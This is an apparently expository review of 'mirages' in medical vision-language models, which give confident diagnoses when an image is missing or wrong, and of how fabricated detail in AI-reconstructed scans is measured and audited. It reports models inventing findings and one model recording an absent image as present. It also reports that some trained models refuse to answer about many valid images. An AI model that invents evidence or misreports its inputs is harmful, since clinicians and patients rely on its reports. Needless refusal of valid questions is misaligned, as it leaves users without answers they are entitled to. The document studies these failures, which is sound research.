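Test designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower on all three tests than when they removed the images without warning. The model did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 academic subjects in one test, MMMU-Pro, and worse in 5. The usual check therefore misses many questions that a model can answer without the image.

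The team suggests that a model told to guess works cautiously from the text, while a model that proceeds as if the image were there also picks up subtler cues. They acknowledge that this is an inference. The warning also told GPT-5.1 to write out its reasons, so the two prompts differed in more than one way.

The researchers propose fixing the tests with a procedure called B-Clean. It runs every model under comparison without images, removes each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The researchers cleaned three tests this way using GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models, and the table shows the effect on GPT-5.1.

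| Test | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Questions left after B-Clean | Accuracy with images on those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% |

The models' ranking changed on two of the three tests, which suggests that the original rankings partly reflected skill at answering without images. However, B-Clean also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would discard all of those.

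Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so the wording of these questions may point to a wrong answer. This could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. A training example consists of an image V, a question Q and an answer A. The standard loss L penalises the model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Their first proposition compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image:

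L(best without image) − L(best) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this quantity is small, and a model loses little by ignoring the image.

Suppose the training data contain many questions such as "Is there a polyp?", and the image always determines the answer. If half of the answers are yes, a model that ignores the image has an average loss of 1 bit per question. If 95% are yes, the loss is 0.29 bits. Medical data may well resemble the second case. According to *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), in typical training data, a question that names a finding is strong statistical evidence that the finding is present.

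Developers also usually build these models on language models trained on huge amounts of text, so the models can easily rely on the question from the start. Some seem to rely on the question alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) sorts systems into those that use the image, those that ignore it and those that behave erratically.

The penalty varies widely between subjects. In the ten that Ahmed and colleagues tested, images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. Where the gain is large, training strongly discourages models from ignoring images, so the first proposition can't explain every mirage.

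The second proposition applies even to a model that makes perfect use of every image it receives. Each training example comes with the right image, so the loss does not depend at all on how the model would respond to a missing or wrong one. Training leaves that response open. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for the question:

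p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*)

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q, estimated from the training data, and v* is the most probable image. In effect, the model reconstructs the missing image from the question and answers about the reconstruction.

This would explain the bias towards disease, because pictures tend to enter textbooks and archives when they show something noteworthy. Suppose 40% of the training photographs that accompany questions about moles show melanoma, but only 1% of the moles that users ask about are melanomas. Given no photograph, a model that followed the formula would answer "melanoma" about 40% of the time.

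The averaging is an assumption. Ahmed and colleagues prove that ordinary training does not determine how a model responds to a missing image, but they do not prove that models average over possible images. The final approximation also requires one kind of image to be much more likely than the rest. Gemini-3-Pro gave a range of diagnoses over its 200 runs, which fits an average over many images better than a single most likely image.

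### Signs of mirages inside the models

A model could also go straight from the question to the answer without forming anything like an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for both possibilities in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, using probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. In this test, unlike those above, the models were given the image, and the aim was to find out whether their answers depended on it.

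The researchers couldn't observe that directly, so they compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the original answer a mirage. If the model said it couldn't answer once the image was removed, they labelled the original answer genuine. They also rephrased questions until the same image produced one answer of each kind, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

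On VQA-RAD, the basic probes correctly classified 75% of Ovis's answers and 72% of Qwen's, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers got 62% and 59% right. The activations therefore contain some information about mirages that the wording does not, but not enough to detect them reliably.

Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 97% and 96%. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

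Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages are either "spurious images", in which the model forms a false internal representation of visual content, or "textual biases", in which it answers from the wording alone. Their evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues. On VQA-RAD, 98% of the mirages concerned questions that another model judged impossible to answer without the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA.

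The division of mirages into spurious images and textual biases is a hypothesis. Under it, spurious images would be reconstructions in nearly the literal sense of Ahmed and colleagues' formula, while textual biases would bypass the image. One of the paper's own checks weakens the hypothesis. If a mixture of the two kinds had confused the probes on the other tests, training only on questions that need the image should have helped, but it did not. Nobody has yet altered the relevant activations to see whether the mirages change.

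### Training a model to decline

If training doesn't teach a model how to respond to a missing image, developers can add examples that do. Ahmed and colleagues do this with a method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). In its first stage, the component that converts image features into language-model input learns to match each question with its own image rather than with others.

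The second stage pairs each training question with four images in turn: the right image, a black image, a real image of the right kind from another case, and an image from a different field. For the last three, the correct response is to decline. The 3,000 training questions, which covered ten subjects, produced 12,000 examples.

The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models, some with more than one random seed, for 15 trained versions in all. On 1,000 new questions with black or wrong images, the original models produced mirages in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. After training, they did so in 2.9% to 18.1%. On MMStar, a test not used in training, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on valid images barely changed.

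A language model judged the answers, using captions of the images. Human annotators confirmed only about 60% of the mirages it flagged in a sample, so the true mirage rates are probably lower than reported, both before and after training.

The main drawback is that the trained models sometimes decline to answer about valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with four seeds, declined on 3.5% to 25.0% of them, and the seeds with the fewest mirages declined most often. One version of InternVL3-8B cut mirages to 2.9% but declined to answer about 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and refusals after training by making the model more or less likely to decline.

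An alternative is to use a filter, such as the detector described in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which works while the model is in use. With the best filters, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced about as few mirages as with TIDE and refused about as often, but the trained model answered more questions about valid images correctly.

The next table shows which training examples matter. Each row gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 questions after second-stage training alone. The first three numeric columns are mirage rates.

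| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, right kind | Wrong image, other field | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
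| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training on valid images alone made mirages nearly universal. This is worrying because many developers adapt models to medical tasks this way. Training on black images taught the model to decline when the image was black, but didn't help when the image was wrong. Training on unanswerable questions about valid images didn't help either. These results support the claim that training leaves open how a model responds to invalid images, but they don't test whether the model answers by averaging over likely images.

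The theory behind the first stage has less support. Ahmed and colleagues prove that one way of contrasting right and wrong images rules out models that ignore the image, but TIDE uses a different score to compare images with questions. When they trained with the contrast from the proof, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

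Wrong images of the right kind remain the hardest case. Averaged over the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B seeds, full TIDE training reduced mirages from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another field, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on images of the right kind. A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, and a photograph of a beer bottle has nothing to do with a question about a colon. But a chest X-ray from the wrong patient shows ribs, lungs and a heart, just as the right one would, so the model has to detect that a particular feature in the question is absent. The remaining errors were most common on chest X-rays.

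In some of these cases, the model may have no way to tell from the image that it is the wrong one. A model asked "Is the heart enlarged?" can answer from another patient's X-ray, which may not show whose heart it is. In an audit of the training data, only 2 of 3,000 wrong images of the right kind plausibly showed what the question asked about. But when two people judged the model's answers in this category, they disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for black images. A hospital that sends the wrong patient's scan to a model will need to catch the mistake from the patient's records.

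### Results for later models

Newer models have not steadily improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, published in August 2025, describes a test that asked models about scientific charts with all the charts removed. An earlier model, o3, answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Asadi and colleagues later reported rates above 60% for a group of models that included GPT-5, so a low rate on one set of questions does not guarantee a low rate on another.

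OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the problem had returned. On a modified version of the chart test, GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 88.8% of the time. OpenAI found that strict formatting rules, such as "Only output an integer", were partly responsible, because they leave no room to say the chart is missing. With looser rules, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 54%, still well above GPT-5.1's.

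There is little direct evidence on models released since Asadi and colleagues' paper. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, and reports that the model avoided inventing content for 93.8% of prompts lacking necessary context, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The missing context was not always an image. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more information in health conversations when some might be missing.

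Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on a related weakness. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from either the plot summary or the poster, and predict what it would answer if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing item. In the median case, this changed 70.1% of the answers, but the median model predicted a change for no more than 9.6% on any of the four tasks. The results suggest that newer models still underestimate what they are missing, although the wrong predictions aren't mirages, because the model needn't describe the missing item. The researchers ran all ten models without extended reasoning, which may have made the predictions worse, but two that they retested with it showed the same pattern.

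### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may detect that an image is missing and still give a diagnosis. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), researchers replaced the images in 60 questions from an Italian state examination with blanks. The model mentioned the blank in 35 of them but declined to answer only 4 to 6. It also defended answers based on a blank about as firmly as those based on a real image, so its firmness did not indicate whether it had been given a real image.

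*Hearsay* (2026) shows how software can miss a model's warning that an image is absent. Its researchers asked GPT-5.4 and a Claude model to diagnose patients from images that were not supplied and to enter the diagnosis in a separate field. For a 65-year-old white man with a skin complaint, Claude entered a diagnosis in 94 of 100 runs. In 62 of those, the accompanying text acknowledged that there was no image. These 62 "hedged mirages" fall outside Asadi and colleagues' definition, but a program that reads only the diagnosis field would treat them like the rest. In all 100 runs, Claude also answered yes in a field meant to record whether an image was present.

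Models don't reliably decline to answer when images are damaged, either. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) gradually degraded images until MedGemma's answers broke down. At that point, the model declined to answer for about 84% of blurred retinal photographs, but only 35% of those with added noise. It almost never declined on a collection of skin lesion images.

### The sex, race and age of the invented patients

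No published study appears to have measured the sex, race or age of the patients whom models invent when an image is missing. *Hearsay* comes closest, but its prompts stated the patient's age (32 or 65), sex and race (white, Black or brown). It compared the invented diagnoses across the 12 combinations and describes them as "demographically structured", meaning that they varied with the patient described. This shows that a stated identity can influence an invented diagnosis, but it doesn't show whom the model would invent if the prompt left these details out.

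The skewed defaults of image generators don't show whether the patients these models invent are skewed too, because a description of a chest X-ray, unlike a picture of a person, can leave out race. If Ahmed and colleagues' assumption is right, the invented patients should resemble those in the training images for the same kind of question. A model trained on skin photographs that mostly show light skin would then describe lesions as they look on light skin. This prediction is untested, but researchers could test it by repeating the 200-seed experiment and asking the model to describe the patient as well as the disease.

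## How fabrication and group differences are measured

The most reliable way to find a false detail is to compare the reconstruction with the real scan. Most papers reduce this comparison to a single whole-image score, such as PSNR or SSIM, which a small false lesion barely changes.

### A false lesion in an average score

PSNR depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) and the highest possible pixel value (MAX):

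PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

Suppose a reconstruction has 256 by 256 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the typical error is 0.05. The MSE is then 0.0025 and the PSNR is 26.02 dB. If the generator also draws a false lesion of 5 by 5 pixels that is 0.4 too bright, the MSE rises by only 25 × 0.16 / 65,536, or about 0.00006, and the PSNR falls to 25.92 dB. A second generator that adds no false content but has a typical error of 0.051 has a PSNR of 25.85 dB, so a developer who chooses by PSNR will pick the generator that drew the lesion.

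SSIM compares the two images in small windows, but most software reports only the average over all windows. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, the lesion overlaps 121 of roughly 65,500. Even if SSIM dropped from 0.95 to 0 in all 121, the average would still be 0.948.

The same weakness appears with real images. Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, made altered copies of an MRI scan, one with a hole and others with changes such as extra brightness or contrast. All the copies had the same PSNR, and SSIM did not single out the one with the hole. They also compared five methods for reconstructing a lung CT scan from less than a tenth of the usual radiation dose. The method with the best PSNR and SSIM blurred the tumour and turned noise into false structures, while the method that showed the tumour best came second to last on both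 scores.

Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of an omission. They added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI scan and reconstructed the scan from a quarter and then an eighth of the data. With an eighth of the data, the lesion disappeared whether or not they used a neural network. Yet the network's image without the lesion had a lower error than a conventional image that was made from a quarter of the data and still showed the lesion.

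Scoring the tumour region separately helps detect erased tumours, because the developers know where to look. It is less useful for false lesions, which can appear anywhere.

### The second fastMRI challenge

A 2020 contest made the problem widely known. Competitors had to reconstruct brain MRI scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual scanner measurements. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) report in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that the three entries with the highest SSIM scores in each of three categories became finalists. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists' images on 18 cases by how well they showed disease.

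The four best teams in the easiest category had SSIM scores between 0.955 and 0.965, but two finalists' networks added false blood vessels near a region where the magnetic field was distorted. Other reconstructions showed an abnormality as a normal brain fold or vessel. Muckley and colleagues note that the images with invented features had high SSIM scores, and that they knew of no automatic method for detecting such features.

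SSIM was still somewhat useful for ranking. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best rating. But SSIM was also very sensitive to irrelevant differences. One team lost about 0.3 points because its program made the air around the head almost perfectly black, while the reference images had noise there.

### Why FID rewards realism

FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of a classifier's internal features for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

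FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The FID formula does not link a generated image to its patient. If a hospital shuffled 1,000 reconstructions so that every patient got someone else's, the FID would not change.

Using FID on smaller areas doesn't solve this. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried FID, SSIM and a form of squared error on small patches with and without fabricated detail. They found no pattern that reliably separated the two kinds of patch.

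### The hallucination index

*Hallucination Index* (Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score specifically for fabricated structure. Its reference is the true image with noise added, so that ordinary noise doesn't count as fabrication.

For a true image x, let p be the distribution of reconstructions x̂ over many noisy measurements and many runs of the model. Let q be the distribution that results from adding noise to x directly, at the level visible in the reconstructions, with no learned model involved. The index is the Hellinger distance between them:

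H(p, q) = √( 1 − ∫ √( p(x̂ | x) · q(x̂ | x) ) dx̂ )

The index is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. To make the calculation manageable, Tivnan and colleagues treat both as bell curves. They tested the index on electron microscope images of brain tissue, with 64 simulated noisy measurements of each. As their diffusion model removed more noise, the squared error fell and the index rose.

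For the same error, a cleaner image gets a worse score on the index. For a single pixel, if p and q are bell curves with the same variance σ² and their means differ by Δ, then H = √(1 − exp(−Δ²/8σ²)). An error of 0.01 gives an index of 0.34 when the noise is also 0.01, but almost exactly 1 when the noise is 0.001. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge that the index is always 100% for models that claim to produce noise-free images, which makes it useless for comparing them.

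Xia and colleagues list further limits in their report on nuclear medicine:

- A lower index may mean fewer false details, but nobody knows what value is unacceptable in a clinic.
- Simple bell-curve noise is a poor model of PET noise, and an estimate from one uniform region, such as part of the liver, may not hold elsewhere in the body.
- The index ignores anatomy, so a false hot spot in the liver counts no more than one in the bowel, where it would usually matter less.

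They suggest computing the index over smaller regions and giving important organs more weight. Kc and colleagues found a more basic problem when they calculated Hellinger distances for four MRI scans. A network's reconstructions from a third of the data contained false details but scored 0.230, better than the 0.264 for images from the full data. With only four scans, the difference could be due to chance, but a useful measure should have scored the full-data images clearly better.

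### Checking small patches by frequency

Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), designed their own method, sFRC (scanning Fourier ring correlation), to find false details that occupy only a small area. It divides the reconstruction and the real scan into matching patches of 48 or 64 pixels a side. It then splits each patch into spatial frequencies, from broad shapes (low) to fine edges and noise (high), and calculates how well the two patches agree at each one:

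FRC(qᵢ) = Σ f̂₁(q) · f̂₂*(q) / √( Σ |f̂₁(q)|² · Σ |f̂₂(q)|² )

Here f̂₁ and f̂₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers the points q in ring i, which all have about the same frequency. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement normally falls as the detail gets finer. The program notes the frequency at which it drops below a fixed level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI, and flags the patch if the drop comes too early. To decide what counts as too early, experts first mark k patches that contain known false details. If their agreement drops at frequencies x₁ to x_k, the threshold is

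x_h = max(x₁, …, x_k) + ε

where ε is a tiny margin, so the threshold catches every marked example. For CT, this gave 0.35, which the team relaxed to 0.33 because the method still caught all three types of error they had marked.

The sFRC tests covered three tasks: enlarging coarse CT scans fourfold, reconstructing MRI scans from part of the data, and reconstructing CT scans from only 36 viewing angles. The first two rows of the table are for a GAN trained on smooth CT images.

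| Images tested | Patches flagged |
|---|---|
| Enlarged CT, smooth images as in training | 451 of 12,032 (3.7%) |
| Enlarged CT, sharper images than in training | 787 of 12,032 (6.5%) |
| MRI, full data | 2 of 196 (1.0%) |
| MRI, a third of the data, no network | 60 of 196 (31%) |
| MRI, a third of the data, with a network | 43 of 196 (22%) |
| CT from 36 angles | None at a threshold of 0.33, several regions at 0.50 |

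The flagging rate rises when data are missing or unfamiliar, which is sensible. But the paper does not report what share of false details sFRC detects or how often it raises a false alarm. A medical officer who helped review the flagged MRI patches found that nearly all contained some error. The paper also shows at least one apparent false alarm and several false details that sFRC missed, some of which it caught in neighbouring slices. To estimate detection and false-alarm rates, readers would have to label a sample of the unflagged patches too.

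The CT evidence is also narrow, because all 12,032 patches came from one patient, and so did the five slices that the team used for tuning. sFRC also flags blur and lost features along with invented ones, so someone has to look at each flagged patch to tell a fabrication from an omission.

None of the three tasks involved a wholly absent modality. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* lists turning MRI into CT as a possible use of sFRC, but the method has not yet been validated for it. Tuning would probably be harder for this use, because in faster scanning the fraction of data the scanner recorded can be used to choose a starting threshold, but with a missing modality that fraction is zero.

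### When there is no real scan to compare

PSNR, SSIM, the hallucination index and sFRC all require the patient's real scan. A hospital that has that scan doesn't need a reconstruction, so these measures are for development and audits. FID requires only real scans of other people, but it can't show whether a particular reconstruction is correct.

Xia and colleagues discuss two measures that work without the real scan. One, the "neural hallucination precursor", compares a reconstruction's internal features with a bank of features from the training data, and a large distance to the nearest neighbours is a warning sign. The bank is specific to one model, so distances can't be compared across generators. The measure is also likely to miss the most dangerous cases, since a false tumour that looks like a typical real one should have close neighbours in the bank.

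No-gold-standard evaluation compares methods for measuring quantities such as the average tracer uptake in an organ when the true values are unknown. It assumes that each method's readings are a linear function of the true values plus noise, and that the true values follow a flexible bell-like distribution. From readings on many patients, it estimates how noisy each method is relative to how strongly its readings respond to changes in the true value, and ranks the methods by this ratio. It does not check individual scans, and the linear assumption may not hold for a neural generator.

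Running a generator repeatedly can also reveal arbitrary errors, though not consistent ones. Only new information about the patient, such as a later scan or a biopsy, can show which bright spots in the smudge example are real.

### Testing what people and programs do with the images

Task-based testing measures whether a reader or a program gets the right answer from an image, rather than the quality of the image. Delfino and colleagues describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which three readers looked for cancer that had spread to the liver. The readers rated low-dose CT scans reconstructed with AI slightly higher than standard scans, 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5, but found fewer lesions on them. They found 136 of 161 lesions on the AI scans and 159 on the standard scans. Because the AI scans also used less radiation, the study can't show how much of this difference was due to the software.

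Xia and colleagues recommend that specialists draw a box around each false detail, describe it briefly and grade how serious it is. They need the real scan because a convincing false lesion can fool them. Each reader should also interpret some real scans twice, so that researchers can separate the effect of the reconstruction from the reader's ordinary inconsistency.

For a downstream model, the most informative test has three versions of the same case: one with the real modality, one with the reconstruction and one with the modality withheld. The share of the modality's value that the reconstruction recovers is

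(score with reconstruction − score with nothing) / (score with real data − score with nothing)

In the glioma study, this is 98% for enhancing tumour but only 46% for the tumour core. The version with nothing in place of the missing input is essential because it shows whether the reconstructions help. A model that scores 80% with them, for example, might score 82% without them. For vision-language models, the same version shows how many answers did not depend on the image.

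Researchers should also count the answers that a reconstruction changes. If it corrects five diagnoses and makes five correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same, but five patients are worse off. The test should use the downstream model that the hospital runs, not one retrained on synthetic scans.

Hospitals can't assume that a manufacturer has done any of this. According to Delfino and colleagues, many imaging devices enter the US market for general use based on laboratory measurements and sample images. This evidence usually does not cover specific clinical tasks.

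### How to build a group audit

An audit of group differences can use patients who do have the modality in question:

1. Fix the groups, the findings and the smallest difference that would matter before looking at any results.
2. Take patients with complete data, hide the real scan, and reconstruct it with the same software and settings that the hospital uses.
3. Have readers who don't know which scans are real mark the findings on both versions, then compare the two.
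4. For each group, divide false additions by the number of patients without the finding, and omissions by the number with it.
5. Run the downstream model with the real scan, the reconstruction and nothing, and count its errors in each group.
6. Report every rate, and every difference between groups, with a confidence interval.

If the reconstructions show people, the audit should also count how often they change a person's apparent group. It should split results by diagnosis where there are enough cases, because a group with more disease can have more errors even if the generator is equally accurate for equally sick people in every group.

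Counting additions and omissions separately matters because a combined total can hide differences between groups. If a generator invents lesions mostly in one group and erases them mostly in another, both groups could have the same total number of errors, although the consequences differ.

Fabrication rates measured in small groups are imprecise. One false lesion in 50 patients is a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 11%. Running the generator 20 times on each patient doesn't produce 1,000 independent observations, because each patient's runs share the same anatomy and observed scans.

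### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a generator adds a false lesion to 2% of scans in one group and 4% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group has to be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The audit needs patients without the lesion, since only they can have a false lesion. Adding majority patients helps only up to a point. Even with nine majority patients for every minority patient, the audit would still need roughly 560 to 800 minority patients, depending on the statistical test.

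Published test sets are far smaller than this. The next table covers the test sets of three studies described earlier, on the assumption that a minority makes up a tenth of each.

| Study whose size is used | Patients tested | Minority patients at 10% | False lesions expected at 2% | False lesions expected at 4% | Chance of seeing none at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | 123 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 61% |
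| Gkotsis and colleagues | 335 | 34 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 25% |
| Ruffle and colleagues | 1,109 | 111 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1% |

With 12 minority patients, an audit would most likely find no false lesions, even at the higher rate. With 111, it would probably find some, but would have only about a one in four chance of showing that the rate was higher than in the majority. Omissions are usually even harder to study, because only patients who have the finding can be used to measure them. A report of "no significant difference" from samples like these is almost no evidence about whether the rate is doubled.

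Average reconstruction error needs far fewer patients, which is probably one reason why researchers test it instead.

### Patients with data and patients without

Even a large audit can include only people whose scans exist, while the generator will serve people whose scans do not.

Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, show how this affects a related estimate, the value of a modality. They studied 98,397 adults who had both an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a heart ultrasound, and asked how much a chest X-ray adds to the ECG in detecting structural heart disease. Only 12,587 (13%) had a recorded X-ray. Among those patients, about 5% of the total information on the disease came uniquely from the X-ray. Correcting for who gets X-rays reduced the figure to 1.8%.

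The correction gives each recorded patient a weight of 1 / P(recorded | C), where C stands for the characteristics that determine whether the data exist. Recorded patients of a type that rarely gets an X-ray therefore count more. Choi and colleagues apply the weights when both training and testing a model, which gave the most accurate estimates in their simulations.

The heart result is less dramatic than the percentages make it look. The X-ray's unique information was 0.01, to two decimal places, both before and after the correction. Its share fell mainly because the estimated information common to the X-ray and the ECG rose from 0.10 to 0.48. The study did not use generated scans or compare demographic groups, although Choi and colleagues note that some groups have more complete records than others.

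The same reasoning applies to auditing a generator. The audit is concerned with patients who lack the scan, so the weight would be P(missing | C) / P(recorded | C). Suppose the generator invents lesions in 2% of patients with severe symptoms and 6% of those with mild ones. If 80% of the patients with a real scan have severe symptoms, an unweighted audit will find a rate of 2.8%. If only 20% of the patients without a scan have severe symptoms, their true rate is 5.2%. Weighting each severe case by 0.25 and each mild case by 4 gives the correct 5.2%.

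Weighting makes the estimates less precise. With these weights, 1,140 patients provide only about as much information as 350 unweighted ones, so the audit would need around 3,700 patients per group.

Weighting also assumes that the data are missing at random given C, which nobody can verify from the records, and that every type of patient has some chance of being scanned. The second assumption fails for patients whose kidney disease rules out gadolinium. They have no real contrast scans to compare with the synthetic ones, and weighting can't make up for that, even if a hospital audits its synthetic scans on thousands of other people.

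## Ways to prevent or limit the harm

Developers and hospitals can limit the harm from reconstruction by leaving the missing input blank, training the generator differently, showing how uncertain its output is, or requiring a real scan before anyone acts on a synthetic one. Leaving the input blank is the simplest remedy and sometimes the most accurate.

### Leaving the gap empty

In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of model on incomplete physiological recordings. They also used one dataset, PTB-XL, to test whether reconstruction helps. It contains about 21,800 electrocardiograms, each with 12 leads that record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. They treated each lead as a modality. They either removed whole leads at random or cut gaps into every lead, then filled the missing data with zeros or a diffusion model's output. They trained a separate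 classifier on each version. The table shows the results when half of the data was missing.

| What was missing | Classifier | AUC, zeros | AUC, diffusion | Macro-F1, zeros | Macro-F1, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole leads | CLIMB | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.496 | 0.448 |
| Whole leads | Flex-MoE | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.461 | 0.341 |
| Whole leads | ShaSpec | 0.846 | 0.825 | 0.614 | 0.598 |
| Gaps within leads | CLIMB | 0.798 | 0.812 | 0.457 | 0.487 |
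| Gaps within leads | Flex-MoE | 0.706 | 0.744 | 0.404 | 0.427 |
| Gaps within leads | ShaSpec | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.630 | 0.631 |

Reconstructing whole leads made every classifier worse, while filling gaps made them all at least slightly better. The same was true when 20% of the data was missing.

When whole leads were reconstructed, CLIMB and Flex-MoE lost more macro-F1 than AUC, while ShaSpec lost slightly less. Macro-F1 can fall further because it is more sensitive to rare diagnoses. The F1 score for one diagnosis is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, taken over five diagnostic groups in PTB-XL. If a classifier stops recognising a group on which it used to score 0.6, macro-F1 falls by 0.12, whether that group includes 20% of patients or 1%. Flex-MoE's macro-F1 also fell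 by 0.12, though smaller losses on several groups could explain that too. The AUC in this study also weights diagnoses equally, but it depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. F1 also falls if the ranking is right but the probabilities for a rare diagnosis are too low to reach the cutoff.

The experiment is limited because the diffusion model could not use the other leads when reconstructing a lead. When a whole lead was missing, the model had no information about the patient and could only generate a typical-looking lead at random. This is the worst case in the earlier Gaussian example, where a random draw has twice the squared error of a constant. A generator that used the remaining leads might do better than filling the missing lead with zeros.

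With a suitable classifier, leaving out missing leads reduced performance only slightly. ShaSpec, which separates the features that modalities share from those specific to each, had an AUC of 0.865 on complete recordings and 0.846 with half of the leads missing. The AUC of FuseMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends inputs to specialised subnetworks, fell from 0.677 to 0.602. Mixture-of-experts models had the largest losses in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and missing rate. A hospital that often lacks a modality may therefore gain more from changing its downstream model than from adding a generator.

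*Conditional Imputation for Within-Modality Missingness in Multi-Modal Federated Learning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses PTB-XL, but its diffusion model, CondI, can draw on the other leads. (Federated learning trains one model across several hospitals without pooling their patients' data.) The researchers hid 20% of the time steps in 628 recordings and compared the classifier's internal features with those from the complete recordings. Filling the gaps with CondI instead of zeros brought the features closer to the complete-recording features for more than 99% of recordings by straight-line distance, and for about 76% by direction.

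In a separate test, diagnostic accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points higher with imputation than without it. The published percentages match a test set of 628 recordings, so the difference is two to four recordings, from a single training run. A short gap is much easier to fill than a missing lead because it has real signal on both sides, but even for short gaps the benefit to patients is unproven.

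### Using absence as information

A model can also learn from the fact that something is missing. Jeong and colleagues do this with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. At each question about a feature X with cutoff q, the tree can split the cases in two ways:

- X ≤ q or X is missing, against X > q
- X ≤ q, against X > q or X is missing

If q is set below every possible value, the first split separates people who lack the value from people who have it, so the tree doesn't need an invented number.

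Ordinary trees choose each question to improve accuracy. Jeong and colleagues instead choose all the questions together, to minimise

classification error + λ × group gap

The gap between groups can be a difference in accuracy, false positives, false negatives, or both kinds of error. A larger λ gives fairness more weight. Finding the best tree is slow, so the method stops each search after 60 seconds and combines the votes of about 30 imperfect trees. Training takes half an hour.

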